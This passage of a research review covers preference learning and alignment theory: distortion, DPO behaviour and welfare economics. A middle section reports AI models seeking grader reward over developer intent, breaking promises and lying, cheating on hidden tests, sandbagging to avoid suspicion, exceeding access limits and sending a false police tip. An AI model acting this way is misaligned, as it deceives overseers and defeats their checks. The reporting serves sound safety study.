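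Whitfill and Slocum present two further pieces of evidence against Bradley-Terry. First, their labellers' prices cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would. This evidence seems weak, because the formula describes how often people pick each answer in a given pair, not how gaps vary from pair to pair. Second, a model trained on prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on marks. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model was trained on prices, but it suggests that prices contain information that marks don't.

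*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) notes that preference data sets increasingly grade how strongly one answer is preferred over another, and its method predicts the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. These grades still don't establish that one large improvement is worth five small ones. In *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), image generators trained on full scores did better on all five measures than those trained only on which image won. But full scores also give the order of the losing images, so the comparison doesn't show how much knowing the size of the gaps between images helped.

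### Distortion

It is even harder to recover how strongly people prefer one answer over another when the comparisons come from many people who want different things. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the average value users could get from the best policy to the average value they get from the policy a training method chooses. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the available value.

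In their model, every user values each answer somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with gaps multiplied by a number β. A higher β means more reliable choices. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited users:

| β | How often a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion |
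|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

More reliable users make the problem worse. Users make mistakes more often when little is at stake, so how often they do is the only sign of how strongly they feel. A user who never makes a mistake gives the same mark for a trivial improvement as for a vital one.

The proof constructs a population whose comparisons don't reveal which answer is best. In an example with β = 5, 2.5% of users value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.5% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The first group almost always picks A, and the second picks against it only 51.2% of the time, so every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons. Yet A is worth 0.025 on average, about 2.5 times the average value of any other answer. If there are many answers, no method can do much better than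 guess which one is A.

When β is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, which is twice this minimum. Gölz and colleagues also give examples where the penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the distortion grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning achieves the minimum. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats on average, so it doesn't need to reduce everyone's preferences to one set of scores.

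*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, defends RLHF by tracing the exponential losses to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model tends to give. Without that mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. This makes the exponential examples less worrying, but it doesn't remove the minimum distortion.

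Distortion is probably much lower in real populations than in the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and checked the results against ratings they had held back. With Nash learning, distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.28, meaning the group got 78% of the value it could have had. Their method, which can serve different groups different coffees, reduced it to 1.08. However, the test covered only four options, and the stakes were low.

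Asking each person slightly more can also help. In the example with answer A, if each user compared A with two other answers, the people who love A would pick it both times. The two results would then match 51.2% of the time instead of 50%, which is enough to identify A if there are many users. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can reveal what types of people there are. It also mentions asking for the best of three answers and recording how long people take to decide.

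### How few numbers are enough?

Computer scientists studied distortion in elections long before applying it to AI. In the standard version, people rank all the options without mistakes, and each person's values add up to 1. The losses can be enormous. Suppose 10,000 people vote on 100 options, each option is the favourite of about 100 people, and option W wins by a single vote. W's supporters might value every option equally at 0.01, while nobody else values W at all, so W's total value is about 1. Almost everyone else might split their value equally between their favourite and option X, giving X a total value of about 5,000. With m options, the worst-case loss for a rule that doesn't choose at random grows as m².

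Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, asked how much a few numbers would help. If everyone states the value of their favourite among m options and the option with the highest stated total wins, the loss is at most a factor of m. Nobody values any option more than their favourite, so the best option's total can't exceed the sum of all the stated values, and the winner has at least 1/m of that sum. In the example, W's supporters would state a total of about 1 and X's supporters about 100, so W would lose. Asking everyone about their top k options reduces the bound to 1 + (m − 1)/k, which is 10 for 100 options and 11 questions each.

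Results improve when each question depends on the earlier answers. A binary search finds the last option in each person's ranking that is worth at least, say, a tenth of their favourite, and the rule treats every option ranked between the two as worth a tenth. Repeating this for several fractions takes about (log m)² questions per person, where m is the number of options, and keeps the loss below a fixed factor however large m is. The method still works if the answers are wrong by a constant factor. It also works with questions like "is this at least five times better than that?", so people don't have to state values.

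With m = 100 options, (log₂ m)² is about 44, so the savings are large only when there are many more options. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports a conjecture that about log m questions would be enough.

The one-question result also applies to Whitfill and Slocum's problem if we replace people with prompts and options with candidate models. If a developer comparing two models marks the better answer to each prompt and states how much that answer is worth, the rule guarantees at least half of the best possible total. Marking the better answers without stating their worth guarantees no fraction of that total, because one prompt could matter more than all the others combined.

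### Updates that improve everything at once

Some researchers instead try to avoid trade-offs during training by looking for updates that improve every objective. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, trained models on 92,858 pairs of summaries with two objectives, quality and brevity. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was longer, so the objectives conflicted. Knowing the direction of improvement on each objective was therefore enough to choose between the summaries in about 40% of pairs, somewhat fewer than the half we would expect if quality and brevity were independent.

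When two pairs of summaries conflict, some updates may still improve both quality and brevity. Suppose an update can change two of a model's parameters. Quality improves fastest in the direction (1, 0) and brevity in the direction (−0.5, 0.87), so the two gradients are 120 degrees apart. A developer who gives quality a weight of 0.8 and brevity 0.2 would normally add the gradients in those proportions. This step improves quality by 0.70 but worsens brevity by 0.20, even though other steps would improve both.

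An older method, multiple gradient descent, takes only steps that make no objective worse, much like inertia in the restaurant. According to Chen and colleagues, this is often too restrictive, and the method can stop at an arbitrary point where no small step improves everything. Their method starts with the weighted step and adds a correction towards the objective that fares worse. In the example, with the correction strength they used for two of their models, the new step improves quality by 0.56 and brevity by 0.09. They also use the developer's weights to cap the correction, because the uncapped correction often favoured the less important objective too much.

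If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, no correction can help. The same method then takes a step that improves quality by 0.36 and worsens brevity by 0.36, because quality has the larger weight. During training, the method uses up the improvements that make no objective worse. But Chen and colleagues prove that training settles only where the weighted sum of the objectives has stopped improving, so the weights still determine the result.

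In experiments with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, rival methods with unequal weights generally improved the favoured objective at the expense of the other, while this one improved both. On safety data, with a high weight on harmlessness, the new method was slightly less harmless than its rivals but much more helpful, so whether it did better overall depends on the weights. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses the same method for up to five objectives and gives them equal weights.

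### Does training on "A beats B" make A likelier?

Training a model on the judgment that answer A is better than answer B does not always make it more likely to answer A. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) tested this on six Llama models by comparing each answer's score before and after a training step. They found that the preferred answer's score sometimes fell and the rejected answer's score sometimes rose.

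They prove that a weaker guarantee holds for DPO and many similar methods. If you add the comparison with a small weight and retrain to the nearest optimum, the gap between A's score and B's doesn't shrink. But both scores can fall, as long as B's falls at least as much as A's.

*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) gives an example in which learning that answer A is better than answer B lowers A's score. The example scores each answer with a weighted sum of two numbers, so the complexity of neural networks can't be the cause. The numbers are (1, 0) for A and (2, 0) for B. Suppose the first number counts apologies. Learning that A is better pushes the weight on apologies down, say from 0 to −1. A's score then falls from 0 to −1 and B's from 0 to −2, while an answer with no apologies stays at 0 and now ranks above both.

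The model has correctly learned a direction, so the answer it extrapolated to may be just what the labeller wanted. But nobody compared that answer with A, and one apology might have been the right number.

The same thing can happen to probabilities. Suppose a model gives A and B a probability of 30% each and all other answers 40%. After training, A might have 20%, B 5% and the others 75%. The ratio of A to B has risen from 1 to 4, so this counts as progress under DPO. But the model now gives the preferred answer less often, and most of its answers are ones nobody has marked. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that accuracy measured from these ratios can't detect the problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both answers towards zero.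 *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that recent work links this to pairs of very similar answers, and that removing such pairs can help more than extra training on good answers.

Bareilles and colleagues give conditions under which A itself is guaranteed to become more likely, but they consider these conditions unlikely to hold for language models. One system that meets them gives every answer a separate score. It never makes A less likely by mistake, but it also learns nothing about answers that no one has compared.

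A reward model that scores all answers with the same parameters can even reverse a preference that everyone shares. Suppose all labellers rank a 200-word answer first, then 300 words, then 100, then 50, and the reward model's score is just length multiplied by a weight. The longer answer wins five of the six possible comparisons, so the fitted weight is positive, and the reward model ranks 300 words above 200. An optimizer would then choose the 300-word answer over the one everyone prefers, or a 3,000-word answer if it could write one. Real reward models use far more features and would easily get this case right. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a theorem that similar reversals exist for a wide range of training methods when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and later work extends the theorem to richer models.

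## Which parts of the alignment problem remain if directions are all an AI is given?

Suppose a designer has a complete list of attributes, knows which direction is better for each, and has written a rule that forbids making any of them worse. The system might still not follow the rule, or might satisfy it only by changing the instrument readings. If the attributes include how well different people's lives go, the rule may also forbid almost every action.

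### Knowing a rule and following it

One language model might do what its developers intend, while another does whatever it predicts its grader (the program that scores its outputs) will reward. The two behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), includes a simple example of reward-seeking, in which a user asks a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text mentions a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

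Højmark and colleagues tested whether models follow the grader by changing what the models believed about its preferences. Stating those preferences in the prompt isn't reliable, because some models recognize the test and side with the user for that reason. The researchers instead took two copies of each model and trained them further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that the company's leadership prefers the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy adopts the style it thinks the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

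The experiment needs the two authorities to conflict. In early trials with only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that a fictional EU law required, because it inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law.

The researchers applied the method to four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The tendency to side with the grader on coding style grew during the run, while the balance between the other authorities changed much less. They then tested honesty with a task where the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can't finish the job without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

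| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Switching the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and 68 in the late one. The late snapshot already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing the job did not create this behavior. Those documents also stated that the leadership demands honesty, which had little effect. In one transcript, the model recalled the leadership's position but lied after noting that the grader would fail an honest answer.

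A model like this might keep content diversity above its baseline only while it expects a grader to check. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and safety training might have changed the result. The effect also varies between models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two other models on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Cheating raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

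Released models also get around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where its Claude models worked around limits on what they could access, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide when asked to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages.

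Anthropic deliberately gives little detail about its cases, so it is hard to tell whether the models disregarded a rule they knew or misread the situation. Either way, a better list of signs or weights wouldn't have helped, because nobody needs to know how to trade one value against another to see that false tips to homicide detectives are bad.

A designer can also enforce a rule from outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a testing environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A one-sided rule seems well suited to this kind of enforcement because each action either breaks the rule or doesn't. But the outside check has to predict how the action will affect each attribute, and it relies on measurements that the model may be able to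 influence.

### Raising the reading without raising the attribute

In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. As Højmark and colleagues recount, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. "More tests passed is better" was the right direction for programs written honestly, but a program whose author has seen the tests can pass more of them without being a better program.

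Looking for implausibly high readings may not catch this. An earlier Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious.

To see how much a false reading can matter, suppose the recommender's designers measure community well-being with a survey, and the system can influence who answers it. Raising the reading by z this way uses only z²/100 units of the 100-unit budget, while real improvements use as much as before. The designers know that all four attributes count equally, so they have the system maximize the sum of revenue, engagement, diversity and the survey reading. It uses 96% of the budget to influence who answers the survey. The score reaches 102, but the real attributes end up at about 0.98 each, for a true total of 3.9.

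If we add the no-weights version of the one-sided rule and start from (2, 2, 6, 6), revenue, engagement and diversity can't fall below 2, 2 and 6, because their readings are accurate. The same optimizer now ends with a true total of about 10.7, well below the starting total of 16, so the guarantee against loss has failed. But only the attribute with the false reading has fallen, whereas in a weighted score that reading could offset losses in every attribute. This is an advantage of leaving out the weights, though it disappears if the system can fake all four readings.

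A designer could add protection by measuring well-being in several ways and requiring that no measure fall. This helps as long as the system can't influence all of them, but each extra measure makes random noise more likely to block a good change.

### A veto for every person

So far, well-being has been a single number. If the designers instead treat each person's welfare as a separate attribute with a positive sign, one state dominates another when at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement, and according to the Pareto principle, it makes society better off. The principle became central to welfare economics after Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that there is no scientific way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Applying it doesn't require deciding how large one person's gain must be to justify another's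 loss.

The drawback is that every person gets a veto. A random proposal has a 1 in 1,024 chance of helping all of ten people with independent interests, the same as for ten independent attributes. Shared interests raise the chance, but it is still small for a large population. Under the earlier model, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of people, about one proposal in 10,000 would help everyone in a town of 10,000.

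The vetoes also protect whatever distribution people start with. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen pointed out that an economy can be Pareto optimal while some people live in luxury and others nearly starve, as long as the starving can't be helped without taking something from the rich. He called such a society "perfectly disgusting". An AI system that followed the one-sided rule for each person's welfare couldn't make a billionaire slightly worse off to prevent a famine, but it could approve any number of changes that benefit only the billionaire. Choosing a more equal baseline would avoid this, but then someone would have to decide which distribution is fair, and the rule was meant to make that kind of judgment unnecessary.

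In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each suggested a test for approving changes that hurt some people. A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. It passes Hicks's if the losers couldn't pay the winners enough to give it up. Suppose a new tram line is worth $50 million to commuters and costs shopkeepers $20 million in lost trade. The line passes Kaldor's test because the commuters could pay the shopkeepers $20 million and still be $30 million better off. It also passes Hicks's, because the shopkeepers would pay at most $20 million to stop it, less than the $50 million the commuters would need to give it up.

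Neither test requires anyone to actually pay compensation. Sen objects that if the commuters do pay, the change is a Pareto improvement and the test is redundant, and if they don't, the shopkeepers are still worse off, even though the commuters could have paid them.

Adding up gains and losses in money also brings back a trade-off weight, because it counts a dollar equally whoever receives it. A policy that gives $1,000 to someone with $1 million and takes $900 from someone with $10,000 would count as an improvement. If welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, as economists often assume, the poorer person's loss is about 94 times as large as the richer person's gain.

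A change and its reversal can both pass Kaldor's test, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose Ann has two loaves of bread and Bob has one bottle of wine, and a policy would leave Ann with one loaf and Bob with two bottles. Both prefer one of each to two of the same. After the policy, Bob could give Ann a bottle. He would still have the one bottle he started with, and Ann would have one of each, which she prefers to two loaves. Reversing the policy passes in the same way, because Ann could then give Bob a loaf. A system that applied this test without requiring the compensation could switch back and forth forever.

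People may also disagree about signs. If some residents want more late-night bars and others want fewer, they share no direction for the number of bars, and a rule that respected both groups would have to keep the number as it is. The designer could replace "number of bars" with each resident's satisfaction, which has a positive sign for everyone, but this brings back the vetoes.

Even unanimous agreement can be a problem when people have preferences about each other's lives. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen imagines a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, one prudish and one not. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, nobody reading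 it ranks above the prude reading it, and the other man reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the other man. These three rankings form a circle, so a system can't always follow unanimous preferences and also let each person decide what he reads.

### Can a language model supply the weights?

Trade-off weights could settle many of these conflicts, and they may no longer be hard to obtain. A designer who wants weights for ten attributes could ask a language model the 65 questions from Ge and colleagues' method and have answers within minutes.

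Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, makes a more general version of this point. It is addressed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that alignment is very difficult. Barnett separates three things:

- An AI might understand human values without telling anyone what it knows, or might lie about it.
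- People might have a function that they can consult to learn how good any outcome is.
- An AI might care about the values in that function and act on them.

Barnett argues that MIRI used to think it would be hard to build a function that people could consult to judge outcomes, partly because human values are so complex. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a man wishes for his mother to get far away from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. The wish left out her health, and a complete wish would have to include everything else he values. But GPT-4 could already answer most ethical questions sensibly and usually did what users meant. Barnett concluded that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. He doesn't claim that MIRI expected AI to lack understanding of human values, or that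 current models care about them.

The main reply is that getting an AI to care was always the hard part. Soares describes most of the problem as "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all" and considers the choice of target a smaller matter. He also recalls people arguing that an advanced AI could of course work out human values by reading Wikipedia and watching people. Barnett cites older statements in response, in which MIRI researchers treated both specifying the goal and getting an AI to pursue it as serious problems. Bensinger has conceded that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to understand language so well so early.

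Barnett seems right that the weights have become much easier to specify. MIRI had allowed for something like this when it suggested that a procedure for learning human values might be far shorter than a description of them. But the replies are right that this doesn't solve the problem of getting an AI to adopt those values. The late snapshot of o3, for example, could state what its developers wanted and still do the opposite.

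A further objection is that average human judgment may not be accurate enough for a strong optimizer to maximize. Barnett considers that standard unreasonable, because the wish in Yudkowsky's essay only needed to capture an ordinary person's judgments. This is a fair reading of the essay, but the objection doesn't depend on the essay. Cross and colleagues showed that a proxy can rate nearly every state correctly and still rate the worst one highest. An optimizer that uses a language model to rate billions of possible outcomes will find the ones the model overrates, much as GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to learn about the hidden tests. Barnett's evidence comes from ordinary requests, where nothing is searching for such mistakes.

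### The trade-offs that models reveal

It also matters which weights a model supplies. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500 that ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They put each question in both orders to reduce the effect of position. They then gave every outcome a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the formula

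P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

matched the models' choices as closely as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so an outcome with a higher mean wins more often, and the gap matters less when the utilities are more variable.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign of more complete preferences. This is weak evidence that capable systems fill in the gaps in their preferences, because the models had to answer "A" or "B", and those answers can't distinguish unranked outcomes from equally good ones.

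To find exchange rates, the researchers asked about different quantities of the same good and fitted the curve

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b,

where N is the quantity and a and b differ from good to good. Two quantities trade evenly when their utilities are equal. By this method, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. It valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Presumably nobody at OpenAI chose these weights, and Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny favouring one country over another if someone asks it directly.

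The exact ratios deserve some caution. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of (difference in b)/a. A difference of 2.3 gives a rate of ten to one when a is 1, but a difference of only 1.15 gives the same rate when a is 0.5. So a modest preference can produce a shocking ratio if the curve flattens quickly. The logarithm also makes going from 10 lives to 20 worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, which hardly anyone would accept as a policy for saving lives. If a model's choices do fit this curve, its developers probably didn't intend that trade-off either.

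These weights also predict behaviour imperfectly. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest estimated utility a little over 60% of the time. A designer who infers weights from a model's answers can't assume that the model will act on them. The answers also may not be sincere. Højmark and colleagues later found that models may choose an answer because they think they are being tested, and this applies to questionnaires about values too.

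Averaging several models' answers may not remove the bias, because it would not remove errors that all the models share. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more similar as the models grew more capable, and they suspect this is because the models learn from overlapping data.

Developers can try to replace unwanted weights. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly with profiles based on US census data, then trained a model to match the assembly's preferences. This reduced the model's political bias, including in scenarios it hadn't been trained on. The result is encouraging evidence that developers can change weights on purpose, but the citizens were simulated, and someone still had to choose the assembly's members and decide how to combine their views when they disagreed.

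A designer can use a model's weights without fully trusting them. If the readings are accurate and the system follows the one-sided rule, the weights only determine which of the permitted changes the system makes. When all four of the recommender's attributes are protected, starting from (2, 2, 6, 6), an optimizer that uses up the slack ends with a true total of 17.5 under the worst weights and 19.5 under the best, so badly biased weights reduce the total by at most 2 units of value.
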